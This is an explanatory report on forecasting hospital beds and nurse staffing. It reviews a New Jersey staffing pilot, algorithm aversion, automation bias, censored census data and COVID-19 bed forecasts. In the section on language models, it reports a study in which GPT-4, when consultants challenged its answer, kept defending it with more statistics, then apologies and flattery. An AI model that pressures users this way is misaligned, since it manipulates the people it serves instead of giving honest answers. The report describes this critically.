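In the best-documented hospital pilot, the most common reason nurse leaders departed from the recommended staffing was that they could not find enough nurses. Planners may also distrust a model, or know something relevant that it does not use.

These causes can look identical in a staffing record. Suppose a system recommends 22 nurses and 19 work the shift. The manager may have ignored the advice because last week's forecasts were too high, or because a new clinic was going to take some of the patients. Or the manager may have phoned every nurse on the list and found only 19. Evidence that the model is accurate might persuade a manager who distrusts it, but it would not fix a shortage of nurses.

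### The Hackensack pilot

In *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the base and surge method, described earlier, at Hackensack University Medical Center in New Jersey. Its adult emergency department handles about 90,000 visits a year. The before-and-after study, run in 2022, compares 57 days of the department's usual practice with the next 69 days, when nurse leaders received the system's recommendations.

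The hospital set base staffing for the pilot six weeks ahead. Each morning, the system forecast the next day's arrivals and emailed the leaders a recommended number of nurses. If this was higher than the number already scheduled, the leaders offered extra pay to nurses willing to come in. The system never recommended fewer nurses than were already scheduled. Leaders used links in the email to report whether they had followed the recommendation and, if not, why.

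On test data, the forecast behind the base schedule had a typical error of 11.3 patients and an average percentage error of 13.4%. The day-ahead forecast had a typical error of 10.0 patients and an average percentage error of 12.1%.

| Measure | Usual practice | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 244.8 | 249.0 |
| Base nurses on duty, on average | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Surge nurses on duty, on average | 10.0 | 7.5 |
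| Average wait | 0.49 hours | 0.55 hours |
| Average length of stay | 9.55 hours | 9.14 hours |
| Patients who left without being seen | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Nurses in the department at the start | 60 | 53 |
| Nurses with more than five years' experience | 18 | 13 |
| Share of nursing hours worked by travel nurses | 27% | 19% |

Hu and colleagues estimate that staffing cost $162 less per hour during the pilot, or $1.4 million less per year, after adjusting for patient numbers, waits and other differences. Patients waited nearly four minutes longer on average, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in length of stay and in the share of patients who left could be due to chance.

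Leaders reported following the recommendation on 12 of the 69 day shifts (17.4%) and being unable to find enough nurses on 28 (40.6%). They also often said they had called in more nurses because they expected more patients than the system had forecast. Hu and colleagues do not report whether those patients came.

The staffing figures make a real shortage of nurses plausible. The department started the pilot with seven fewer nurses than it had at the start of the comparison period, and it offered the same extra pay however short the notice. But a shortage is also an easy reason to give, and a leader who thought the recommendation was too high might have chosen it too.

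Hu and colleagues suggest paying more for late calls or using local agencies. They also suggest calling nurses later, when the forecast is more accurate, but that would probably make nurses even harder to find. Calling them earlier looks more promising. The forecast behind the base schedule used little more than the day and time, yet its typical error was only 1.3 patients larger than the day-ahead forecast's. The error of a forecast made three or four days ahead should fall between the two, so the department would lose little accuracy by giving nurses more notice.

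### Did the recommendations save the money?

The department saved money while leaders were mostly not following the advice. On average, it had 3.5 fewer nurses on duty than the system recommended. Hu and colleagues do not work out what full compliance would have meant, but their figures allow a rough calculation:

| | Average number of nurses on duty |
|---|---|
| Usual practice (11.1 base + 10.0 surge) | 21.1 |
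| Pilot (11.1 base + 7.5 surge) | 18.6 |
| Recommended during the pilot (18.6 + 3.5) | 22.1 |

If the leaders had found every nurse the model recommended, the department would have had one more nurse on duty than before the pilot, instead of 2.5 fewer. Growth in patient numbers accounts for less than half of that increase.

The 3.5 figure comes from only 69 days, but the base schedule supports it. The system's base schedule for the pilot averages 21.6 nurses around the clock, close to the total recommendation of 22.1. The department was therefore about three nurses short of its base schedule, before counting any surge nurses the system added.

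Dividing the $162 saving by the 2.5 missing nurses gives about $65 per nursing hour, close to the $67.50 that the earlier New York simulations assumed for a surge nurse. The drop in nurses could therefore account for the whole saving. At $65 per nursing hour, following the model's recommendations fully would have cost about $65 an hour more than the usual practice.

Extra nurses might still have been worth the money if they had shortened waits. Hu and colleagues estimate that each nurse missing from the recommended number added two minutes to patients' waits, with a further 2.3 minutes when staffing was more than 20% too low. The two-minute figure probably overstates the effect of adding a nurse. The regression includes the numbers of base and surge nurses as separate terms, so the figure compares hours with the same number of nurses but different recommendations. Adding a surge nurse changes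 both the shortfall and the number of surge nurses, and together these terms imply a wait only about 0.8 minutes shorter, though that estimate is imprecise.

The department may have made a reasonable trade. About ten patients arrive each hour, so an extra wait of 0.06 hours each adds up to 0.6 hours. The department saved $162 in exchange, or roughly $260 for every extra hour of waiting. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much the hospital values shorter waits and on the strain on nurses, which the study did not measure.

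Staffing followed patient numbers more closely during the pilot, with the average squared gap between the two falling by 34%. Better timing of surge shifts may explain part of the improvement, but the gap also shrinks whenever the average number of nurses moves closer to the average need. The study had no comparison department, so it cannot separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of having fewer nurses available to call in.

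### What German stroke units want from a forecast

Doubts about whether anyone could act on a forecast may also affect whether hospitals want one. In the summer of 2025, Braadt, Proell and colleagues surveyed the heads and senior doctors of German stroke units about a proposed tool that would use weather and air pollution to help forecast how many beds a unit would need (*Stakeholder perspectives and requirements for environmental-data-driven capacity forecasting in stroke care*, 2026). Of the 58 who replied, 44.8% saw a need for such a system, 44.8% did not, and the rest did not take a side.

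Because 95% of respondents considered digital tools useful in hospitals, the split does not seem to come from a general dislike of software. Braadt and colleagues did not ask why respondents saw no need, but one reason may be that a warning of extra patients is of limited use to a unit that cannot staff extra beds. Of the 21 units that explained why they had closed beds, 19 named a shortage of nurses. Respondents also rated opening more beds as less feasible than discharging patients sooner or transferring them.

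About 71% wanted a forecast 24 to 48 hours ahead, which would give them time to arrange transfers and change staffing. Most said an increase of three or four beds would be large enough to matter, and 81% wanted the forecast event to be more than 80% likely.

Braadt and colleagues doubt that weather data alone could meet this standard, because a stroke unit admits few patients a day and the number varies by chance. A hypothetical unit that averages four admissions a day has an 11% chance of admitting seven or more on a given day, if admissions follow the Poisson distribution. A hot night that raised the average by 14%, about the effect that Braadt and colleagues cite, would increase that chance to only 18%. The forecast average would have to rise to about nine for the chance to reach 80%.

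Waiting for 80% certainty may also be a mistake. Under the newsvendor rule, a planner who thinks a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus should add a nurse whenever the chance of needing one is above 20%. Waiting for an 80% chance would make sense only if a surplus were four times as bad as a shortage. A planner who waits that long would ignore many useful warnings, and might then conclude that the model rarely helps.

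Braadt and colleagues think the result probably overstates demand for the tool, because only about one in six certified units took part and the survey's title mentioned forecasting. The survey included no nurses, and none of the respondents had used the tool. Although 84% expected to use it at least daily, far fewer saw a need for it.

### Algorithm aversion

Some people reject a model even when they are free to use it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm.

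In their first experiment, 361 people predicted how well past business students had done compared with their classmates, using facts from the students' applications. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

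People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though, among those who saw both the model's results and their own, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentile points on average and the participants' by 27. Seeing their own errors did not discourage people from using their own forecasts in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which the participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They also found it when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's.

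A bed manager who checks yesterday's forecast every morning is in a similar position to the people who saw the model's results. A census model that misses by four patients on average will be visibly wrong on most days, even if the manager would have missed by six. The manager may never learn about that larger error unless someone records the manager's own predictions.

#### Letting people change the forecast

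A later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), tested whether people would accept a model if they could change its forecasts a little. Participants knew the model's average error before choosing between its forecasts and their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals.

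| Task | Chose a model they could not change | Chose a model they could change | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' maths scores, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% | 10 percentile points |
| States' airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% | 5 ranks |
| Students' maths scores, online | 47% | 71% | 10 percentile points |
| Same | 47% | 71% | 5 percentile points |
| Same | 47% | 68% | 2 percentile points |
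| Bicycle rentals, online | 51% | 74% | 50 bicycles |

People who could change a forecast by only two points accepted the model almost as often as those who could change it by ten. Most changed it by less than they were allowed to. People who could adjust the forecast also earned more than people offered a fixed model, because more of them used the model.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants how the model turned the weather and time of day into a forecast. The share choosing the model was 64% with this explanation and 60% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

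Changing the forecasts made them less accurate. People who saw the bicycle model's forecasts and could change them freely missed by 100 bicycles on average, compared with about 80 for the model alone. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a similar trade-off among 292 people. Allowing adjustments raised the share who chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person by seven percentage points, but made decisions less accurate. Participants were less likely to adjust a recommendation when it was among the worst.

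A hospital could therefore gain very little by allowing adjustments. Suppose a census model's forecasts are off by an average of 4 patients, managers' own forecasts by 6, and model forecasts that managers adjust by 4.5. If managers behaved like the people in the bicycle experiment, 51% would use a fixed model, which they couldn't adjust, and the average error would be 5.0 patients. If they could adjust the model, 74% would use it and the average error would be 4.9. If adjusted forecasts were off by more than about 4.6 patients, the hospital would do better with the fixed model, even though only about half the managers would use it.

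That calculation leaves out information that planners have and the model lacks, as the experiments did. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants the same facts as the model, so people who preferred their own forecasts were usually making a mistake. Limiting every change to two patients might make a hospital's model more acceptable, but it would block the kind of large, well-informed adjustments that helped most in supply chains.

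### How far does the aversion reach?

Later research has found less aversion to algorithms than the first experiments suggested, and sometimes the opposite. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. A review by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covering 76,142 people, found that consumers' average aversion to AI was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. *Why our minds sometimes say no* (MIT Sloan, 2025) describes another review, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the decision does not need to take account of individual circumstances.

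That finding suggests that a forecast of tomorrow's total census would meet less resistance than a prediction of when a particular patient will go home. Nobody seems to have tested this with bed managers.

In the experiments closest to hospital planning, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025, *Not So Averse After All*) gave business practitioners two forecasts and asked them to produce their own. One forecast came from a person and the other from either a second person or an algorithm. Participants showed very little aversion to the algorithm. Kotzian and colleagues argue that earlier experiments partly measured people's attachment to forecasts they had worked on themselves. If so, a nurse manager who has spent an hour estimating next week's demand may resist a model more than a manager who sees the model's forecast first.

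Participants did treat algorithms differently in one respect, because they were less likely to notice a forecaster's better record when the forecaster was an algorithm. A hospital that installs an accurate model therefore cannot assume that its managers will recognize its accuracy. Showing them the records of both the model and human forecasters may help. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2024) reports an experiment in which information about the accuracy of both kinds of forecast could remove the effect of feedback on people's choices.

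Whether people are willing to use an algorithm also depends on the kind of mistake they see it make. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments in which people avoided algorithms more after mistakes that even someone with little expertise could spot than after equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. They reacted in much the same way to a human adviser's blatant mistakes.

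A hospital model that has no data on ward closures may predict patients for a ward that staff know is shut. The manager is right to override the forecast that day, but may distrust the model for months afterwards.

Planners may also override a model they trust, to show that the hospital still needs them. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) formalizes this idea mathematically for workers whose employer cannot observe their skill directly. Skilled workers depart from the algorithm because they have better information. Less skilled workers then also override it, because always copying it would reveal that they have nothing to add. The argument is theoretical, but it fits Fildes and Goodwin's suspicion that supply-chain staff made many small adjustments to show that they were doing their job.

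Participants in a study by Kotzian and colleagues believed that their superiors were more sceptical of algorithms than they were themselves, but this belief did not affect how much they used the algorithms. The participants' jobs did not depend on their answers, however, so the pressure on a real manager could be stronger.

### Separating disagreement from shortage

A hospital can separate disagreement from inability by recording three numbers for each shift: how many nurses the system recommended, how many the manager wanted, and how many worked. Here are three invented shifts:

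| Shift | Recommended | Wanted | Worked | Disagreement (wanted − recommended) | Shortage (worked − wanted) | Manager's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 22 | 22 | 18 | 0 | −4 | Nobody else available |
| Tuesday | 22 | 25 | 21 | +3 | −4 | Nearby emergency department closed |
| Wednesday | 22 | 19 | 19 | −3 | 0 | Last week's forecasts were too high |

A log with only the recommended and actual numbers would show gaps of 4, 1 and 3 nurses. The manager would seem to have followed the advice most closely on Tuesday, despite disagreeing strongly and being just as short of nurses as on Monday. The Hackensack average of 3.5 missing nurses could hide the same thing, because some leaders there wanted more nurses than the system recommended.

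A more accurate forecast would not have produced more nurses on Monday. The hospital could instead offer higher pay, give nurses more notice or share staff with other units. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when capacity is short, better predictions from software that flags people for services need not lead to better results.

For Tuesday and Wednesday, the hospital should compare the number of nurses wanted with the number each shift needed. If shifts like Wednesday's usually need 22 nurses after all, the manager should see those results next to the forecasts.

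## What goes wrong when planners trust a forecast too much?

Planners who stop checking a forecast may keep following it after conditions have changed. They may also get no warning that it is wrong. A hospital that runs out of beds or nurses often records fewer patients than the number who needed care, which makes a forecast that was too low look accurate.

### Automation bias

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself. Nobody seems to have measured it among bed managers or finance officers, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

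The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A hospital that requires a long written explanation for every override may therefore discourage managers from correcting bad forecasts. Choosing from a short list of reasons would take less effort.

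People are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental load is high, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. A bed manager has the least time to check a forecast when the emergency department is crowded, which is also when Vural and colleagues' model made large errors.

Automation bias seems weaker in people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong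 advice on easy items, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Counting only the wrong forecasts a planner follows is a poor test, because a planner who overrides every forecast would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must also measure how often people leave correct output alone. For a nurse manager, that means counting the good forecasts changed as well as the bad ones followed.

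### Do people prefer advice from an algorithm?

Logg and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a bed manager expects 100 patients, sees a forecast of 110 and settles on 104, the weight is 4/10, or 0.4.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw a second estimate of 163 pounds and revised their guesses. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the estimate if told it came from an algorithm and 30% if told it came from other people. Even those told it came from an algorithm trusted it too little. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was only one pound off, so most people would have done better to adopt it outright.

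Logg and colleagues found that experience made people less willing to take advice. They gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who discounted advice from both people and algorithms. When given an algorithm's advice, the professionals were less accurate than members of the public who had the same advice. Experienced hospital planners may also be more likely to rely too little on forecasts than too much, but this evidence is weak because the study asked only three questions, about world events and car sales.

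In another of the experiments, two-thirds of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over their own, but they had not yet seen it make a mistake. Seeing its errors might have made them less willing to use it, as happened in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. A finance officer, who waits a year to see how an annual forecast turned out, may therefore trust a poor one for longer than a bed manager, who sees results sooner.

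Later work has not found a general preference for or against AI. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* lists sales forecasting among the impersonal tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave nearly the same weight to a personal AI assistant (0.41) as to a human expert (0.44). Zehnle and colleagues found a slight average aversion to AI among consumers, but add that attitudes are changing quickly and depend partly on how researchers measure them.

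### When conditions change

A forecasting model projects patterns from past records into the future, so it can be wrong when conditions change. Suppose a neighbouring hospital permanently closes its emergency department, and 12 more beds are occupied each day than before. A forecast that averages the same weekday over the past six weeks will start out 12 patients too low. The gap shrinks by two patients a week, so the forecast takes six weeks to catch up. If a new admission rule instead means that some patients are treated at home, the forecast will be too high until the weeks before the change drop out of the average.

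A new variant of a disease is harder to spot because its effect starts small. *Forecasting local hospital bed demand for COVID-19 using on-request simulations* (D'Ambrosio, Kociurzynski and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool built in Freiburg for German hospital managers. The tool estimates how many people each infected person infects, then either holds that number steady or extends its recent trend. It also assumes that vaccination continues at the previous week's pace. Users can include a new variant, but they have to enter its share of cases and its advantage over the older virus themselves.

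Suppose infections are steady, and a new variant makes up 2% of cases. Each person with the variant infects 50% more people than a person with the older virus does. With the tool's growth formula and its default of five days between one infection and the next, a forecast of steady infections would go wrong like this:

| Weeks ahead | Variant's share of cases | Cases above the forecast |
|---|---|---|
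| 2 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | 38% | 58% |
| 8 | 66% | 186% |

For the first two weeks, the gap would look to a manager like ordinary forecast error. By the eighth week, cases would be almost three times the forecast. The calculation ignores growing immunity and changes in behaviour, both of which would slow the rise. A manager who had read about the variant could have added it to the forecast in the first week.

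### Full wards hide demand

A ward with 20 beds can never record 24 patients. If a model learns from past census figures, it learns how many patients the hospital had room for, which on busy days is fewer than the number who needed a bed. Statisticians call such records censored. Here are ten invented days on a 20-bed ward, assuming that patients who don't get a bed go elsewhere:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
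|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients needing a bed | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 18 | 19 | 20.0 |
| Recorded census | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 19.0 |
| Patients without a bed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The average in the recorded census is only one patient too low, but the busy days are missing from it. A planner who wants enough beds on 80% of days needs 22, but judging by the census, 20 are enough every day.

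The accuracy record is misleading too. A model that forecasts 20 patients on each of days four to eight has zero error when measured against the census, but it is off by an average of two patients a day when measured against the number who needed a bed.

The problem gets worse if the hospital acts on the average. Suppose it cuts the ward to 19 beds, and demand over the next ten days is the same as before. The recorded average falls to 18.5, which looks like a further drop in demand, while the total number of patients without a bed rises from 10 to 15.

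The solution is to count everyone who needed a bed, including patients still waiting for one, as the Geisinger model does. A hospital would also have to add patients it sent elsewhere and operations it postponed for lack of a bed. If nobody kept those figures, an analyst can at least mark the full days as "20 or more" and use a statistical method designed for censored data. The result depends on an assumption about how demand behaves above 20, which the analyst cannot check against the old records.

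### A low forecast can make itself come true

Staffing can limit the census in the same way as beds. Suppose 24 patients will need a ward tomorrow, but the forecast is 20. At four patients per nurse, the manager schedules five nurses. The ward can then take only 20 patients, and the other four wait in the emergency department. Because the census is 20, the forecast appears to have been right, even though 24 patients needed the ward.

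Trusting a forecast too much can hide its errors. Suppose a model predicts 20 patients for a unit, and the manager schedules five nurses, who can care for only 20. If 24 patients need beds, the unit admits 20 and records a census of 20. The forecast then looks accurate, which gives the manager a reason to trust it again. If analysts retrain the model on that census, it will learn that such days bring 20 patients. If the manager had distrusted the forecast and scheduled six nurses, the unit would have recorded 24 patients, and the error would have been visible.

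High forecasts are less likely than low ones to come true just because planners act on them, since adding nurses does not bring in more patients. But a high forecast can prevent the crowding it predicts if the hospital responds by postponing operations. The Hackensack system limited the risk from low forecasts by never recommending cuts to the base schedule.

### When only the middle number reaches the meeting

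A forecast can also mislead planners when it is reported without its prediction interval. Yang and colleagues give the example of a county expected to have 100 patients in hospital with COVID-19. One hospital usually takes 5% of them, so its point forecast is five patients. If the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval is about 80 to 120 patients for the county and 1 to 10 for the hospital. The county total is therefore unlikely to be more than 20% off, but a manager who hears only "five" may assume that the hospital forecast is just as dependable, when the actual number could be twice as high.

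Even that interval assumes that the county forecast is right and the hospital's share is known exactly. Yang and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for errors in both. They also expected that if the county forecast was too low one day, it would be too low the next, so a planner should not count on tomorrow's error to cancel today's.

### COVID-19 bed forecasts in 2020

The forecasts of spring 2020 had most of these problems at once. The disease was new, there were few records, and officials had to make large decisions within days.

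In late March, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, forecast that US hospitals would be about 64,000 beds short at the peak in April. Its 95% interval ran from about 8,000 to about 250,000. The upper bound was about 30 times the lower, so a planner who passed on only the 64,000 figure left out how uncertain the forecast was.

In New York, Governor Andrew Cuomo said that the state might need as many as 140,000 hospital beds and that it had 53,000. The number of patients in hospital with COVID-19 peaked at just under 19,000 in mid-April. The 140,000 may have included patients without COVID-19, but even if such patients had filled all 53,000 beds, the total would have been about 72,000, or roughly half of 140,000. The state had ordered hospitals to increase their capacity by at least 50% and to stop non-urgent surgery. A temporary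 hospital in a Manhattan convention centre treated about 1,100 patients.

England made similar decisions. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in mid-March that, even with measures such as isolating the sick and shielding the elderly, demand for intensive care would reach at least eight times hospital capacity. NHS England told hospitals to free 30,000 beds and to postpone all non-urgent operations by mid-April. The temporary hospital it opened in London had room for 4,000 beds and treated 54 patients in the first wave.

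We can't judge the Imperial estimate by those empty beds, because it described what would happen without a lockdown and the government imposed one a week later. The IHME forecast is easier to judge because it assumed social distancing. *Learning as we go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that the next day's deaths in a state fell outside the first IHME model's 95% interval as much as 70% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Later versions had wider intervals but no better point forecasts. The evaluation covered only deaths, but IHME calculated bed needs from its death forecasts, so the errors carried over to its bed forecasts.

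#### Was it right to prepare for the worst?

Defenders of these decisions reply that planners were right to prepare for a bad case even where it did not occur. The newsvendor rule partly supports them. If running out of intensive care beds is far worse than having spare ones, a hospital should expect most of its spare beds to stay empty, so an unused ward does not prove that planners made a mistake. England also faced the bad case later, with about 34,000 COVID-19 patients in hospital in January 2021, compared with about 19,000 at the April 2020 peak.

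The argument is weaker for cancelled surgery, because a false alarm harms other patients. In the earlier example of a hospital expecting 25 COVID-19 patients, the chance of having to cancel procedures was 14%. At that chance, cancelling in advance is worthwhile only if being caught unprepared is more than about six times as harmful as cancelling needlessly (0.86/0.14). If the true chance is 5%, being unprepared has to be more than 19 times as harmful. The decision therefore depends on the probability, which the early models estimated poorly.

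A hospital can often prepare without committing itself. Leaders at the California centre that Yang and colleagues worked with agreed in advance on the order in which they would cancel procedures, based mainly on each procedure's urgency and the usual length of hospital stay afterwards. Making the list took little effort and harmed nobody.

Preparing for a bad case was sensible in March 2020, when nobody could rule it out, but keeping surgery closed for months was harder to defend once local counts showed that the beds were empty. Hospitals still have no agreed way to judge how much preparation is enough. In *Optimizing Emergency Response in Hospitals*, Petanidis, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 142 studies of surge planning and found no standard measures of readiness.

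### Language models that produce or explain forecasts

Managers can now ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make a forecast or explain one. No study seems to have tested this with hospital planners. Research in other fields suggests that a fluent explanation makes people follow a forecast more often, whether or not the forecast is right.

The clearest evidence comes from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive written explanation.

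People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not improve. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, so people with explanations seemed worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when given no explanation or a neutral one, compared with about 23% when given a persuasive one, though that gap could be due to chance. Participants were members of the public, and a bed manager who knows the hospital might spot a weak explanation more easily.

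An explanation can still save time. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes planners at a cloud computing business who use a language model to find out why a demand plan has changed, which now takes minutes instead of about a week. But the time saved doesn't show whether the explanations are correct, and planners could also be accepting wrong ones faster.

Questioning the model may not help. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4, an older model, to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they challenged its answer, the model usually defended it with more statistics, and then with apologies and flattery. This finding comes from classifying the model's replies, so it doesn't show how many consultants gave way. Still, a manager who doubts an explanation should check it against the hospital's own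 records instead of asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. As another remedy, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust in the system is low.

Language models also make their own errors when they produce the numbers. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested several models on repeated orders in the newsvendor problem. In one setting, GPT-4o moved its next order towards the latest demand 82.5% of the time after its smallest errors and every time after its largest. People left their orders unchanged more than 60% of the time, even after large errors. A nurse manager who asks such a model for Tuesday's staffing after an unusually busy Monday may get a number that is too high.

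Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models extended recent trends in share prices too far and gave ranges that were too narrow. A planner who applied the newsvendor rule to such a range would keep too small a buffer. Newer models may do better on both counts, but a hospital can find out only by scoring their forecasts as it would any others.

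*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives a language model the planner's job of adjusting a statistical forecast. The model may make only certain kinds of change and must support each one with evidence. This would leave a better record of the changes than many planners keep, but the hospital would then need someone to check the adjustments as well as the forecast.

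### Alarms, baselines and repeat tests

An error alarm tells planners when a forecast has started to miss in one direction. Suppose a census model is right on average, and its daily errors have a standard deviation of five patients. A nearby closure then adds six patients a day. An analyst could set the alarm to go off after any single error of more than 10 patients, or after any week in which the average error, counting direction, is more than 3.8:

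| Alarm | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of detecting the closure in its first week |
|---|---|---|
| Single day | 28% of weeks | 81% |
| Weekly average | 5% of weeks | 88% |

The weekly alarm is better on both counts, because chance errors partly cancel over a week but the effect of the closure does not. These figures assume that each day's error is independent of the last. Real census errors often run in the same direction for several days, which causes more false alarms, so the hospital should set the limits from its own past errors.

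An alarm based on the census can't detect capped demand or a self-fulfilling forecast, because the recorded error in both cases is zero. A hospital also has to watch for signs of unmet need, such as patients waiting for a bed, transfers to other hospitals and postponed operations. If waits are growing while the forecast looks increasingly accurate, the forecast is probably too low.

Planners can check whether the model is still worth using by comparing it with a simple baseline, such as the census on the same weekday a week earlier. A good model should normally be more accurate than this baseline. After a lasting change such as the closure, the baseline adjusts within a week, while a model trained on several years of records may stay wrong for months. If the baseline has been more accurate for several weeks, planners should use it until analysts have repaired the model. The baseline comes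 from the same census, so it needs the same correction for patients who never got a bed.

Scheduled re-testing catches slower changes that never trigger an alarm. The hospital should repeat the test on recent data at fixed intervals and whenever it opens a ward, changes an admission rule or replaces its records software. Somebody has to be responsible for this, because a model that nobody re-tests will keep producing a number every morning, and a bed manager cannot tell from the number that the model is out of date.

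## How can a planner's knowledge be combined with a model's?

The most promising approach is to ask planners only for information the model doesn't have, and let software do the rest. When people see a model's forecast and then choose the final number themselves, they tend to pick one between the model's number and their own, whether or not they have any extra information. Much of the evidence comes from online experiments and retail, but several studies of operating times used hospital records.

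### The trouble with splitting the difference

Suppose a model predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes. The surgeon knows of a complication that will add 40 minutes, and the model has no data on it. But the surgeon expects the routine part to take 100 minutes when it will take 120, and so estimates 140 in total. After seeing the model's prediction, the surgeon lowers the estimate to 130, but the operation takes 160.

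The next patient needs the same operation and has no complication. The model again predicts 120 minutes, and the surgeon again expects the routine part to take 100. Averaging the two gives a forecast of 110 minutes.

| Operation | Model | Surgeon | Even average | Actual time | Model plus what only the surgeon knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With complication | 120 | 140 | 130 | 160 | 120 + 40 = 160 |
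| Without complication | 120 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 120 + 0 = 120 |

The surgeon relied too much on the model in the operation with a complication and too little in the one without. Giving the model a different fixed weight would not have helped, because the average error over the two operations is 20 minutes whether the surgeon ignores the model, adopts its forecast outright or chooses any point in between.

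In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm the same weight each time, even though their private information was valuable for some predictions and worthless for others. This habit, which the researchers call naive advice weighting, raised participants' prediction error by 20% to 61%.

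A planner can therefore give a model's advice a weight that looks sensible on average but is wrong on nearly every day. A bed manager who always moves 45% of the way towards the model's forecast, as people did on average in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, moves too far on the day a nearby emergency department closes and not far enough on an ordinary Tuesday. A hospital could check for this by recording managers' forecasts before they see the model's, then comparing the weight they give the model on days with and without a stated reason for departing from it. If the two weights are about the same, the managers are probably just averaging the forecasts.

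Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling people which facts the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they still could not see how it used them. In another experiment, the researchers steered people towards departing from the algorithm's forecast only on the basis of information the algorithm lacked, instead of averaging that forecast with their own, and error fell by 34%.

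A list of the facts the model uses is easy to provide. If surgeons know that the model uses the procedure, the patient's age and their own past operating times, but not the scan report, they can see that they should mention a finding on the scan but needn't mention their reputation for speed, which their past times already reflect. Bohlen and colleagues found that explaining how a model works did little to make people choose it, but a list of inputs can still help people who already use the model decide when to depart from it.

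### Asking only for the missing part

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it does not use, instead of asking them for a forecast. They call the answer the private information adjustment. In the example, the surgeon would answer 40 minutes for one patient and zero for the other, and both predictions would be right.

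Their argument rests on random error in human judgement. A simplified version shows how it works. Let M be the model's forecast, and suppose M is right about the routine part, so the operation takes M + s minutes, where s is the effect of what only the surgeon knows. A surgeon who gives a full forecast says

M + u + s + v,

where u is the surgeon's error about the routine part and v is the error about s. Software can subtract M, which leaves s + u + v. A surgeon who gives only the adjustment says s + v. Both answers contain the private information, but the full forecast also contains u, an error about something the model already had right.

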